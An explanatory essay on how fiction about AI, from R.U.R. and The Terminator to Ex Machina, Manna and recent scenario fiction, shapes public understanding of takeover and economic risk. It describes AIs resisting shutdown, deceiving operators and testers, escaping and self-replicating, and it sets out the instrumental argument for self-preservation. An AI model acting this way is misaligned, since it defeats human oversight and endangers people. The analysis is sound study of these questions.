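# Fiction about AI and Public Understanding of Economic and Existential Risk

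## What counts as fiction about AI, and which risks are at issue?

Fiction about artificial intelligence (AI) includes novels, short stories, films and television series that feature a thinking machine. In the Royal Society's 2018 report *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, Claire Craig, Stephen Cave and colleagues count any machine to which a storyteller gives intelligence, including androids, automata and cyborgs. They trace this fiction back to Homer's *Iliad*, in which the god Hephaestus has golden attendants with minds and voices of their own. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot" and a plot in which the robots rebel and destroy their masters. Most of the fiction came after 1955, when researchers coined the term "artificial intelligence", and the *Terminator* films, which began in 1984, became its most familiar image in Britain.

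These stories matter to people who study AI policy because most of the public knows little about how AI works. Craig and colleagues argue that people therefore form their expectations of AI from the applications they have used and from prevalent stories about the future.

Scenario fiction, such as *AI 2027* and *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, also counts as fiction about AI. It presents an invented future history in the style of a report or news item, a form that readers associate with fact, and its writers mean it to inform decisions. News coverage, company advertising and scientists' speeches are not fiction, although they borrow from it. In 2018, for example, many British news outlets illustrated articles about AI safety with pictures of the Terminator. This borrowing makes it hard for researchers to tell whether a newspaper reader's fear of AI came from a film or an article.

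### Two risks and two kinds of story

Economic risk is the risk that AI lowers employment or wages, or concentrates income and power in a few hands. For example, a publisher that used to hire three junior copywriters a year might now hire only one, to edit what an AI system drafts, without laying anyone off. Economists have begun to look for roughly this pattern. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, found no effect on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for workers at the start of their careers.

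Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's control over its future. In *Existential Risk*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it slightly differently, as any threat that would end intelligent life from Earth prematurely or permanently wreck its chances of a desirable future. No such catastrophe has happened, so any example has to be hypothetical. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists loss of control over highly autonomous systems, deception and self-replication among the scenarios that experts now discuss. In a case combining all three, an AI system might mislead its operators, copy itself onto computers they cannot reach and keep acting after they try to stop it. If people could never regain control, the outcome would be existential even if nobody died.

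Economic and existential risk can overlap. Bostrom's definition of existential risk depends on whether the harm is permanent, not on who causes it, so an economy in which a handful of AI owners permanently held all power and used it badly could count as both. In less extreme cases, the two risks differ. Economic harm comes in degrees and statisticians can measure it as it happens, whereas an existential catastrophe happens once and no one can collect data on it beforehand.

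In a takeover story, an AI escapes human control and dominates or kills people. In an economic story, the harm comes from lost work, falling wages, management by machines or concentrated ownership of AI. Some works are both (Čapek's robots work as servants before they rebel), and scenario fiction can be either.

### One warehouse, told twice

The two kinds differ less in the technology they depict than in their frame, the way a message presents an issue. In *Framing* (1993), Robert Entman, a scholar of political communication, described framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more noticeable or memorable. He gave frames four functions: defining a problem, diagnosing its cause, passing moral judgment and suggesting a remedy. He mostly had political news in mind, but he named the novel among the texts that can exert this kind of influence.

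He illustrated the point with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One had a certain result, and the other had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that everybody would. When the researchers described the certain result as 200 people saved, 72% of participants chose it, compared with 22% when they described the same result as 400 people dead.

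A storyteller has more freedom than the writer of a survey question, since she can invent facts as well as arrange them. So it helps to fix some facts first. Suppose that a company installs an AI system in its warehouse to assign shifts, order stock and direct the workers who fetch goods from the shelves. Within a year, the system runs the warehouse better than its managers did, with more parcels leaving on time and at lower cost.

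In a takeover story, the system works out that the managers' corrections slow it down. It hides its plans from them, then locks them out of the controls and copies itself to the company's other sites. When the owner sends a technician to cut the power, the system shuts the loading doors behind him.

In a story about economic risk, the system does exactly what the owner asks throughout. The owner dismisses the managers and has the system time every picker to the second. Since the work no longer takes any experience, he cuts the pickers' wage, and he keeps all the savings.

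Researchers have a method for comparing tellings like these. Jones, McBeth and Shanahan (2022), in *A Brief Introduction to the Narrative Policy Framework*, treat a story about public policy as an object with parts that one can identify and count. Its characters are usually victims, who suffer the harm, villains, who are responsible for it, and heroes, who promise to end it. Its moral is typically a policy solution or a call to action. The warehouse stories come apart like this:

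| | Takeover story | Economic story |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | The system answers to nobody | The system answers only to the owner |
| Villain | The machine | The owner |
| Victim | Everyone in the building, the owner included | The managers and the pickers |
| Hero | The technician who reaches the power supply | The picker who organises a strike |
| Remedy | Safety tests before installation, a working off switch, a ban on systems this capable | A wage floor, limits on monitoring, a share of the profits for staff |

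The owner is the villain in the economic story and a victim in the existential one, and the two stories call for mostly different remedies. An off switch would not help the pickers in the economic story, because the machine obeys perfectly and the owner profits from that obedience. A wage floor would not help the people trapped behind a loading door. A few measures might help both groups, such as a rule that a human must be able to overturn any decision the system makes, but the result would depend on which human holds that power.

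The choice of villain also has a long-running academic dispute behind it. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) summarises Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio's argument that debates about AI risk can confuse the autonomy of machines with the autonomy of the people whose decisions drive technological harm. On their view an AI system includes its human actors, so a story with a wicked machine and no owner leaves out part of the system. Someone who thinks advanced AI could slip out of human control will answer that the economic story also leaves something out, because it assumes the machine will obey. Both complaints fit Entman's account, in which omissions are as much a part of a frame as what it includes.

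An audience may not accept the frame. Entman warned that a frame's presence in a text does not guarantee its influence on readers, who bring their own beliefs. A picker who has worked under such a system may watch the takeover film and think mainly about her wages.

### Five things a story might change

Suppose a large audience watches the takeover version of the warehouse story. People who ask whether the film "had an effect" may mean any of five things.

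"Public understanding" may mean knowledge, meaning what viewers believe to be true about AI. A viewer might learn from a film that software can assign shifts, but also come away thinking that such software resents its managers. The term may also mean the level of worry about a given risk. The ranking of worries is a separate matter. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 10, the average viewer's worry about takeover rises from 3 to 5 after a film, while worry about job loss rises from 6 to 7 because the film was set in a workplace. Both levels have risen, but job loss still ranks higher. Takeover could also pass job loss only because a good year for employment made people less worried about losing their jobs.

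Support for a policy is a separate effect. A frightened viewer may want a ban on such systems, conclude that a ban is hopeless, or distrust the government that would enforce it. In a survey experiment summarised by Jones and colleagues, Holly Peterson, Chad Zanocco and Aaron Smith-Walter showed people short narratives about COVID-19. The fearful narratives were more salient than the hopeful ones, but neither sort changed how likely people were to follow official health guidelines. Following health guidelines in a pandemic is not the same as supporting a law on AI, but any of these films could likewise grab attention without changing intentions.

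The fifth is the agenda, the short list of problems that the public or a government is attending to at a given time. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Agendas and Agenda Setting* quotes the political scientist John Kingdon, who defined the agenda as the subjects that government officials take seriously at a particular moment. The public has its own agenda, which may differ from the government's.

Evidence about one of these five is not evidence about another, and the easiest mistake to miss is inferring effects on the agenda from effects on individual viewers. A person can become more worried about both takeover and wages, but a legislature has a fixed number of hours. Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, notes that governments face far more problems than they have attention and resources for, so only some reach the agenda. An experiment on individuals therefore cannot settle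 whether there is crowding out, in which attention to one risk reduces attention to another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about a study by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, who found that people who had read about existential risk were no less concerned about present harms. The finding counts against the idea that reading about existential risk distracts individuals from present harms, but leaves open whether funding and regulatory attention shift away from those harms.

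Kingdon's account also helps show where a film could enter politics. As Landry Signé describes it, an issue reaches the agenda when three things that normally run separately briefly come together: officials recognise a problem, somebody has a workable proposal, and the political mood allows action. A story might plausibly help with the first and perhaps the third, but it seldom supplies a workable proposal. An issue that reaches the agenda may still go no further, since adopting a law takes another round of bargaining.

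Signé reports a study by Daniel Schiff (2024) of social media and the United States Congress, which found that public attention to AI led policymakers' attention overall and on economic issues, but not on ethical ones. Schiff did not study fiction, but his result suggests that whether a story reaches the policy agenda may depend on how it is framed, and that loud public concern about one kind of issue can have less effect than quieter concern about another.

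### The AI Narratives project

The study of AI stories and their possible consequences for policy owes much to AI Narratives, a project that ran in 2017 and 2018. The Royal Society, the United Kingdom's national academy of sciences, ran it with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at the University of Cambridge. *From Homer to HAL*, a feature article by the university, calls it the first large-scale project of its kind. Four workshops in Cambridge and London brought together more than 150 people, including AI researchers, literary scholars, journalists, civil servants and business people. They asked which narratives about AI exist, what influence these have, and how the range of stories might be improved.

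The organisers published their conclusions in December 2018. They treated fiction and non-fiction as a single "narrative ecosystem" that influences AI's "research, reception and regulation". In their account, policymakers may respond to a narrative because it resonates with voters, or the narrative may influence them directly. False hopes could then lead a government not to regulate an industry that needs rules, and false fears could lead it to regulate too heavily or spend its time on dangers that never arrive. Craig and colleagues also saw the future of work and the distribution of wealth as at stake, and warned that talk of robots directly replacing humans distorts the discussion of work.

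The project's evidence was best on the content of stories. Gabriel Recchia's analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles found that control, or the loss of it, recurs in films about AI, but this finding concerns scripts, not audiences. For the effects of stories, the organisers relied mainly on loose analogies with earlier technologies. At a workshop, scientists and practitioners who had lived through the debates on nuclear power, genetically modified crops and climate change described how public narratives had affected them. The Royal Society report presents these accounts as the experiences of individuals, and they concern mostly non-fictional narratives. Hiroshima, Windscale and Chernobyl also affected the debate on nuclear power, so it is very hard to say how much of the regulation came from narratives rather than the events themselves. Some workshop participants thought the fear had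 done good, because it pushed the industry to take safety seriously early on.

There was some direct evidence that fiction reaches professionals. Interviews with AI researchers suggested that science fiction had significantly influenced their field, and Kanta Dihal, one of the project's researchers, noted that a 100-page United States Navy report had cited Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The citation shows that someone in the Navy knew of Asimov, but not that his work influenced any of the Navy's decisions.

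In 2018, then, the claim about regulation was closer to a reasonable assumption than a finding. Craig and colleagues were fairly open about this. They said that their report was not a systematic review, that its conclusions came from workshop discussions, and that further research would "develop the evidence base" on the role of AI narratives in development, regulation and reception. They called for, among other work, a study of how media coverage relates to public perception and policy across countries, which is close to the test the claim about regulation needs. The project was also something of a campaign. Sarah Dillon, one of its leaders, said the team wanted to "convince everyone how powerful AI narratives are". The report's summary warned of "potentially significant consequences" for research, funding and regulation, but the Royal Society's announcement, *Why portrayals and perceptions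 of AI matter* (2018), dropped the word "potentially".

Later work has filled some of these gaps, but unevenly. *Scary Robots* surveyed how far the British public believes utopian and dystopian narratives about AI, but it does not show that stories caused those beliefs. In August 2026, *Method, Mind, and Morality* still described the body of large-scale research on AI discourse as relatively small. Other scholars have meanwhile taken the claim about governments as a starting point. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) sets out to analyse how narratives of AI risk constrain government decisions, and draws on the science and technology scholar Sheila Jasanoff's idea that shared visions of the future shape institutions' agendas and funding.

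## How does fiction portray AI taking over?

Karel Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* combines a takeover story with an economic one. The English stage version of 1923 opens in the office of a factory that makes workers out of synthetic flesh, where a placard advertises them as the cheapest labour. Harry Domin, the general manager, tells a visitor, Helena Glory, that the best worker is the one with the fewest needs, so the engineer who designed the robots removed everything that did not help them work. One robot replaces two and a half workmen and costs three-quarters of a cent an hour, food included. Busman, the business manager, expects any factory that does not buy them to go out of business. When Alquist, the firm's builder, objects that every worker in the world will be unemployed, Domin agrees but promises that within ten years goods will cost next to nothing and poverty will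 end.

Ten years later, workers in America have revolted and smashed the robots, people have armed the robots against the rebels, and governments have bought robots as soldiers. Births have stopped. Universities petition for limits on robot production, but the shareholders refuse, governments want bigger armies and manufacturers keep ordering. Then a robot organisation issues a leaflet ordering robots everywhere to kill all people, preserve the factories, mines and railways, and go back to work. The robots spare only Alquist, because he works with his hands.

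In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, the managers argue about whose fault the uprising is while the robots surround the house. Hallemeier, who trains the robots, blames only them. Dr Gall, the physiologist, blames himself, because he secretly altered a few hundred robots at Helena's request to make them more human, and he thinks this is how they learned to hate. Busman replies that Gall altered only one robot in a million. He blames the sheer number of robots, which the managers never controlled because demand determined how many were made. Alquist blames greed, including the pursuit of dividends for shareholders. Čapek lets all of them make their case, so an audience can attribute the takeover to machines becoming conscious or to a company that could not stop selling them.

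In the epilogue, set a year later, the robots have dug up a billion tons of coal and kept nine million spindles running day and night, and they have no room left to store what they have made. When Alquist asks whom it is all for, their leader, Radius, says they had thought it was for future generations. But the robots cannot reproduce, and Helena has burnt the formula for making more.

### Why a machine might resist being switched off

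Radius tells Helena that he wants to be master over people. Most researchers who take AI takeover seriously think a machine would not need that wish to take over. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), a report for policymakers, traces their argument to Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. Omohundro, a computer scientist, described self-preservation in 2008 as a basic drive of certain AI systems, and Bostrom argued in 2014 that it could emerge in a very capable AI without anyone programming it in.

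The argument goes like this. Give a system some aim, G, and suppose that it always picks the action that makes G most likely. Its operators now reach for the off switch. The system can comply or resist, and it will resist whenever

P(G | resist) > P(G | comply)

where P(G | resist) is the probability of reaching G if it resists. Suppose that the system is the one in the warehouse, and that its aim is to get a big order out on time. It has a 95% chance of managing this if left alone, and the human managers would have an 80% chance without it. If locking the managers out causes some disruption and lowers its chance to 92%, it still does better by locking them out. Feelings do not appear anywhere in this comparison, and neither does survival for its own sake. Changing the aim to curing a disease usually gives the same answer, because a system that is off can do little for any aim.

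Money, computing power and access to other machines work in a similar way. More of them seldom makes an aim harder to reach, since the system can leave any surplus unused. A chess program that has learned only from wins and losses will protect its queen, although nobody programmed it to value queens.

The argument holds only if the system plans towards outcomes, understands what the switch does and can do something about it. Eden notes that Omohundro assumed a restricted class of AI in particular circumstances, such as a free market. The aim must also lack an exception for operators who want to stop the system, and such an exception is difficult to write. Nate Soares and colleagues worked on this problem in *Corrigibility* (2015). If designers give shutdown too little value, the system resists it, and if they give it too much, the system has a reason to get itself switched off.

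### Skynet

In James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984), Kyle Reese, a soldier from the future, briefly explains that the war began because the American military trusted a new network of defence computers to run everything, and the network came to see all humans as a threat and decided in a microsecond to exterminate them. *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) gives more detail. Stealth bombers flown by one company's computers achieve a perfect record, so Congress funds the same company's system, Skynet, which goes online on 4 August 1997 and removes human decisions from strategic defence. It learns fast and becomes self-aware in the early hours of 29 August. When its operators panic and try to shut it down, Skynet fires nuclear missiles at Russia, expecting Russia to fire back at the United States.

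James Cameron's *Terminator 2* gets a good deal right. People hand over control for a sensible reason, since the machines fly better than human pilots. Skynet attacks when its operators try to shut it down, which is also when the argument for AI risk expects conflict. Like a capable planner, it uses other people's predictable reactions, firing at Russia so that the Russian counterattack will kill its operators.

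The plot fits the argument only if Skynet's aim was something narrower than keeping Americans alive. If the military had given it that aim, provoking a nuclear strike on America would be about the worst action available, and the inequality above would favour letting the operators pull the plug. In one narrower reading, from The Conversation's *Terminator 2 in 3D reminds us what we've still to learn*, Skynet may have reacted exactly as its designers had set it up to react, by defending against all attacks, including one from its own side. The article rates the danger of badly chosen goals "highly plausible".

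*Terminator 2* misleads most about self-awareness. Skynet is harmless for 25 days, then becomes self-aware and dangerous. A viewer could conclude that self-awareness is the warning sign, and that a machine with no inner life is safe. But to plan around an off switch, a system only needs to represent the fact that its work stops if its program stops, and be able to act on that fact. This limited kind of self-knowledge doesn't require feelings, just as a satnav doesn't need feelings to represent the car it is in.

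An AI also need not hate people to endanger them. Eden compares the danger to the way people treat other species. Farmers keep pigs in cramped cages because people like bacon, hunters wiped out the sea mink without wanting it gone, and builders who destroy an anthill to make way for a motorway do not hate the ants. He argues that nearly all careful writers reject the idea of a malevolent machine because it assumes that human emotions would arise in software without a cause. Malice is still possible, since a person could order an AI to do something hateful.

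The steel skeleton with red eyes is the most famous thing in the Terminator series, but it plays no part in the catastrophe, which Skynet causes with missiles that people had already connected to it. The robots are there because the film needs something to chase the heroine. The long war that follows, in which human fighters finally destroy Skynet's defences in 2029, also serves the plot. A planner as good as Skynet would have good reason to behave well until it could start a fight without risk of losing.

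*Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003) comes closer on this last point. Skynet spreads through the internet disguised as a computer virus, and the military gives it control of the defence network so that it can remove the virus. The heroes then discover that it has no central core to destroy. In *Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019), the heroes have prevented Skynet, but a different AI, built for cyberwarfare, starts its own war. This shifts the blame from one company's machine to the practice of building such machines.

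### Instructions that conflict, or that a machine follows too well

In Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 runs a spaceship bound for Jupiter. HAL reports that an antenna part is about to fail, but the two astronauts who are awake find nothing wrong with it. They shut themselves in a pod to discuss disconnecting HAL, which reads their lips through the window. HAL kills one of them outside the ship, cuts the life support of three hibernating crew members, and refuses to let the last man, Dave Bowman, back in, saying the mission is too important to let him jeopardize it.

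Kubrick leaves the cause of the original error open. Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same year and the film sequel *2010* (1984) explain that HAL's designers built it to report information accurately, and officials then ordered it to hide the purpose of the voyage from the astronauts. These contradictory orders explain why HAL starts to malfunction, but they are not needed to explain the killings, since HAL has a mission and has learned that the crew plan to switch it off. Better orders would have prevented the conflict, but HAL would still have had a reason to prevent its shutdown. Kubrick blurs this point at the end, when HAL says that it is afraid while Bowman pulls out its memory. A machine might say this because it is true, or because it might make Bowman stop.

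In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), a computer takes over the world while following orders that don't conflict. Dr Charles Forbin builds Colossus to control America's nuclear missiles, on the theory that a machine without fear or anger will keep the peace better than a president. He seals it inside a mountain so that nobody can tamper with it, and the president announces this as a safety feature. Colossus detects a similar Soviet machine and demands a link with it. When the two governments cut the link, the machines launch missiles until the governments restore it. Colossus then takes control and explains in a broadcast that it is doing the job it was built for, which is to end war, and that humanity can have peace by obeying.

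Alex Proyas's film *I, Robot* (2004) uses Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. VIKI, the central computer of a robot manufacturer, notices that people wage wars and poison the planet. It concludes that protecting humanity means taking charge of it, and orders the company's household robots to confine people to their homes and use force on those who resist. Asimov designed his laws to prevent the sort of revolt that Čapek staged, but in the film they lead to one.

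Colossus and VIKI don't hate anyone, and they haven't misunderstood their instructions. Their makers asked for one thing that people value and left out others, such as the freedom to make their own mistakes. Bostrom's standard example, from 2003, shows the same problem without the politics. A team builds a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips, and it converts the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. Čapek's robots, which pile up useless coal and cloth, came close to this eighty years earlier, although nobody gave them that goal. The film machines are easier to defend against than Bostrom's in one respect, because they explain themselves, which would gain nothing for a system that expected opposition. Colossus goes on television, and VIKI debates a detective.

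### Lying to get out

In Alex Garland's *Ex Machina* (2014), Nathan, the owner of a search-engine company, invites a young programmer, Caleb, to his remote house to judge whether a robot named Ava has a mind. Ava lives behind glass. During power cuts, when the cameras are off, she warns Caleb not to trust Nathan, and she lets him believe that she is falling in love with him. When Caleb learns that Nathan will wipe her memory to make the next model, he alters the locks to free her. Nathan then reveals that the real test was whether Ava could use Caleb to escape. Ava and another robot kill Nathan, and she escapes, leaving Caleb locked in the house.

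In *Ex Machina*, the threat of erasure again gives the machine a reason to act, but this machine also has a reason to be charming. If operators watch a system's behaviour to decide whether to release or delete it, a system that wants to get out, for whatever purpose, does best by behaving as they hope. A good test result therefore can't show whether the system is trustworthy or just understands the test. Nathan builds a second, hidden test to get round this, and is killed when Ava passes it. The ending also illustrates Eden's point about indifference, since Ava shows no anger towards Caleb and walks past him once he has no further use. The film departs from the argument by giving her a wish that a human prisoner might have, to stand at a busy junction and watch people. Viewers have long disagreed about whether she is the villain or the victim.

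### Handing over control by degrees

In E. M. Forster's short story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people come to depend on a machine that never rebels against them. They live underground in single rooms, and the Machine brings them food, music and conversation at the press of a button. Over generations they lose the strength to walk far and the wish to see the surface, and they begin to pray to the Machine's instruction book. Even the engineers each understand only a part of the Machine. When it begins to fail, the music goes wrong first and people get used to it. Then the air and the light fail, and everyone underground dies.

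Pixar's *WALL-E* (2008) shows a gentler takeover. Passengers on a spaceship have let machines do everything for 700 years and have grown too heavy to stand up easily. The ship's autopilot holds a secret order from the long-dead head of a corporation never to return to Earth. When the captain finds out that plants can grow there again, the autopilot locks him in his cabin. To turn it off, he has to get out of his chair and walk to the switch.

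The argument about off switches applies to the autopilot, which has an aim and a captain in its way, but not to Forster's Machine, which has no aims. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, provides a theory that fits the Machine. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people as workers, consumers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that this pressure weakens as AI takes over those roles. No single system has to seize power, and there may be no moment at which anyone would think to switch the AI off. Whether people could lose control this way without noticing in time is disputed, since voters and owners can still change course while they hold the legal power to do so. Of all the routes to takeover, this is the closest to an economic story because it begins with machines doing people's jobs.

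### Does the Terminator mislead people?

Some of the people most worried about AI have complained about these films for years. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, recalls that in the early days "every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it". She says people asked to imagine a powerful AI tend to picture a scheming soul, whereas real systems have no malevolence or human intent.

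Eden argues that the image of a robot uprising makes the risk easy to dismiss. He says critics of AI safety attack film plots as though they were scientific hypotheses, and some have even attributed those plots to writers who had explicitly rejected them. One American think tank called Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking fear-mongering luddites. People who know the danger only as a robot uprising will reasonably think it silly, and governments may then have no policy if part of the concern turns out to be justified. Eden cites two press articles as evidence of the misattribution, and his report is self-funded and takes a side in the debate. He shows that some critics argued against films, but not that films caused their skepticism. People who already found the subject far-fetched might have cited films anyway.

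The complaint also confuses the film's plot with the picture that newspapers printed, a metal skull. The picture leaves out the scene in which frightened operators try to turn off a system they put in charge of the missiles, which people who watched the whole film saw. Eden himself acknowledges that some science fiction has greatly improved the understanding of AI's risks, and he says the machines in *2001* and *Ex Machina* are subtler and more rational than those in *The Terminator*.

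Other critics think films mislead in the opposite direction, by making people too trusting. In TechRadar's *Science fiction sold us "good" AI*, Beth Singler, who studies religion and AI at the University of Zurich, points out that an AI in a story has to be able to talk to the other characters, which reinforces the habit of taking fluent speech as a sign of intelligence. The novelist L. R. Lam thinks conscious machines in fiction lead readers to overrate chatbots and believe what they say without checking. Lam also dislikes the lone inventor, as in *Ex Machina* and *Colossus*, because large teams build real AI. Singler does not blame science fiction for how people respond to chatbots, just as she would not blame existing religious ideas when people find god through one.

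### Fiction written to fit the argument

A few writers have based plots on the technical argument. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, published the short story "It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World" online in 2022. The title alludes to Clippy, Microsoft Office's cartoon paperclip assistant, and to Bostrom's paperclip factory. In the story, a researcher at a technology company starts a routine training run that produces a system called HQU. HQU has read a great deal of internet text, including discussions of an AI that conquers the world to make paperclips. It reasons that if it is that AI, acting as that AI would could bring an enormous reward, so even a small chance makes this worthwhile. It escapes through ordinary security holes, takes money and computing power, and copies itself. Branwen links the steps to published research, so readers can check whether each ability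 had some basis in 2022.

Nobody in the story sees a robot, and there is no moment of awakening. The system gets its idea of itself from stories about dangerous AI, so fiction helps cause the disaster, which it never does in Cameron's films. This turn is clever, but it is also one of the more speculative steps in the plot.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues its case directly except for an invented scenario in the middle. A company called Galvanic sets its new AI, Sable, to work on famous mathematical problems. Sable has developed aims that nobody chose, and it hides them. It copies itself out of the company's control, acquires money and human helpers, and eventually releases an engineered disease. It does not kill everyone at once because it still needs people to run the power stations and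 factories. As the disease shrinks the workforce, AI fills the empty jobs until Sable can do without humans. Čapek's robots also replace human workers, but they do so because they are cheap.

These stories correct most of what the films get wrong, but the more steps a scenario has, the less likely it is that all of them happen, even though added detail tends to make a story more believable. Ten steps that each have an 80% chance, given the ones before, have about an 11% chance of all happening. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that their details will be wrong, but argue that someone who plays chess against a far stronger opponent can predict the loss without predicting the moves. The comparison is fair if Sable is that much stronger and has a goal incompatible with human survival. Chess programs have a long record of beating people under fixed rules, but there is no such record for taking over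 a civilisation. The scenario, like *AI 2027* and most fiction of this kind, also assumes near the start that ordinary training would produce a system with hidden long-range aims, which a reader may doubt.

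## How does fiction portray AI, work and inequality?

In fiction about AI's economic risks, the machines usually obey their owners, and people suffer because of what the owners want. In *Cory Doctorow thinks tech executives' story about AI is not an inevitability* (2026), an interview with the Australian broadcaster ABC, Doctorow, a novelist and longtime critic of technology companies, said that good science fiction explores whom gadgets do things for and whom they do things to. Economic stories differ in how the machines harm people, and a remedy that stops one mechanism may do nothing about another.

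### Machines take the jobs

Kurt Vonnegut worked in public relations for General Electric before he wrote *Player Piano* (1952). The novel takes place in Ilium, New York, some years after a war in which America's engineers learned to run its factories almost without workers. They automated the lathes by recording the hand movements of a skilled machinist, Rudy Hertz, on tape and using the tape to control the machines. A central computer works out how many of each product the country needs. People whose work a machine can do more cheaply must choose between the army and a public works corps, which might send a whole crew to mend one pothole.

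In Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano*, the displaced workers of Ilium have comfortable houses, appliances and insurance, but they are miserable because nobody needs them. A cash payment would not solve this, since they already have what it would buy. Engineers are also at risk. Bud Calhoun, a gifted tinkerer, invents a device that does his own job, and his employer dismisses him. Paul Proteus, who manages the factories, becomes the figurehead of a revolt that fails almost everywhere. In Ilium, the rebels smash most of the machines, and then people happily start repairing a drinks machine amid the wreckage.

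The mass loss of work that Vonnegut imagined has not happened so far. American factories have automated a great deal since 1952, but most people who lost work to machines, or their children, found work elsewhere. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains why AI might break this pattern. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into more complex work. A system that could do nearly all mental work would leave them far fewer jobs to move into. Much of the disagreement about AI and jobs is about how general the machines will become. Vonnegut assumes they become so general that only the people in Ilium with the highest test scores have anything to offer that a machine doesn't.

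### Software becomes the boss

Brain's novella *Manna*, published online in 2003, starts with a machine that takes over management and leaves the manual work to people. Burger-G, a fast-food chain, installs a program named Manna on a PC at the back of a restaurant. Manna uses data from the cash registers and the time clock to predict when a bin will fill up, and it directs each of the 50 or so employees through a headset, one small step at a time. The employee says "OK" and gets the next step.

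At first hardly anyone minds Manna. It never shouts, the bathrooms are clean, and the workers' performance nearly doubles. Burger-G then dismisses more than 3,000 managers and assistant managers, saving nearly $100 million a year, and gains another $150 million from better staffing and faster work. The shareholders are delighted and the founder gives himself a raise. The narrator, a 15-year-old employee, thinks the job has become easier, but his father tells him that he is "nothing but a piece of a robot". The novelist Ken Liu has made a similar point more recently in ChinaTalk's *Ken Liu on AI and Freedom*. He thinks the deeper danger of AI lies in systems that train people to behave like machines.

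Brain explains unusually carefully why wages fall. Competing chains have to install Manna to keep up, and soon it runs shops, hospitals and construction sites. The copies of the software then start sharing workers' records. Manna times a worker cleaning a restroom at 4 minutes 10 seconds, tells her that the industry average is 3 minutes 30, and fires anyone who regularly lags. Every other employer can see the record, so a person who loses one job can hardly get another. Workers could once threaten to leave for a better employer, but now every employer uses the same software and offers the minimum wage, although workers produce nearly twice as much as before.

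Economists call this power monopsony, which a buyer has when its sellers have nowhere else to go. It requires very little intelligence from the machine. A ban on trading workers' records, a strong union or a higher minimum wage would all help the people in these early chapters. These measures wouldn't help much in the later chapters, when robots can see well enough to do the physical work too and Manna's owners no longer need workers.

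Brain also criticizes films. His characters do not think of Manna as a robot because the robots they know from films look like C-3PO, the humanoid robot in *Star Wars*. Eden makes a similar complaint about the Terminator, but in Brain's story the image of a walking robot keeps people from noticing a danger that is already present.

### Abundance behind a wall

In Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* (1927), workers live underground and tend the city's machines in ten-hour shifts, while the owners' sons play in gardens high above them. The inventor Rotwang builds a robot and gives it the face of Maria, a preacher whom the workers trust. The city's ruler, Joh Fredersen, wants to use the robot to turn the workers against one another. The false Maria incites them to wreck the machines, which floods their homes. At the end, Fredersen's son joins the hands of his father and the workers' foreman, and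 Fredersen still rules the city.

H. G. Wells found Fritz Lang's *Metropolis* silly, objecting in a 1927 review that an advanced machine civilisation would have no use for drudges, because better machines need fewer people to mind them. But because Lang's city does need its workers, they have a power that the workers in Vonnegut's *Player Piano* lack. When Lang's workers leave the machines, the city stops, so its ruler, Fredersen, has to come to terms with them.

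In Neill Blomkamp's *Elysium* (2013), set in 2154, the rich live on a space station where medical beds can cure almost anything in seconds, while everyone else lives on a ruined Earth under robot police. The hero, Max, works on an assembly line making those robots until an accident gives him a lethal dose of radiation. He dies installing a program that registers everyone on Earth as a citizen of the station. Ships full of medical beds immediately leave for Earth, and a police robot refuses to arrest an intruder because he is now a citizen.

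The machines in *Elysium* obey throughout the film, and only the list of people they serve changes. The film therefore clearly illustrates an argument about ownership, but it also makes the remedy look free. Blomkamp never explains why the rich withheld medical treatment that seems to cost them almost nothing. Sharing real goods, such as hospital beds or land, would require somebody to pay or give something up.

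### Work at a distance

Alex Rivera's *Sleep Dealer* (2008) takes place in a Mexico that the United States has sealed off behind a militarised border. Memo Cruz, a young man from a village whose river a company has dammed, goes to Tijuana and has metal sockets put into his arms so that he can plug into a network at a factory and control a robot on an American building site. A foreman says the United States has got what it always wanted, the work without the workers. People call the factories sleep dealers because the shifts are so long that workers collapse.

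Rivera's robots have no minds of their own, so the film is only marginally fiction about AI. It belongs among the economic stories because it separates a worker's labour from his place in the society that uses it, while the other works treat the two as one. The economy still needs Memo's labour, but nobody who benefits from it has to live beside him, and he can't vote where his work takes place. An American minimum wage might not cover him. In the end, a drone pilot changes sides and destroys the dam, which restores the village's water but leaves the factories running.

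### How output can rise while most people lose

These writers all imagine a country that can produce more than before but where most people are worse off. To illustrate how this can happen, a hypothetical country might have 90 workers, who live on wages, and 10 owners, who live on profits. AI then raises total output by a fifth and lets the owners hire less and pay less.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
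| Total output | 100 | 120 |
| Wages, for all 90 workers | 60 | 45 |
| Income of all 10 owners | 40 | 75 |
| Income per worker | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Income per owner | 4.0 | 7.5 |

Average income rises from 1.0 to 1.2, so a newspaper could truthfully report that the country is 20% richer, even though nine in ten people have lost a quarter of their income.

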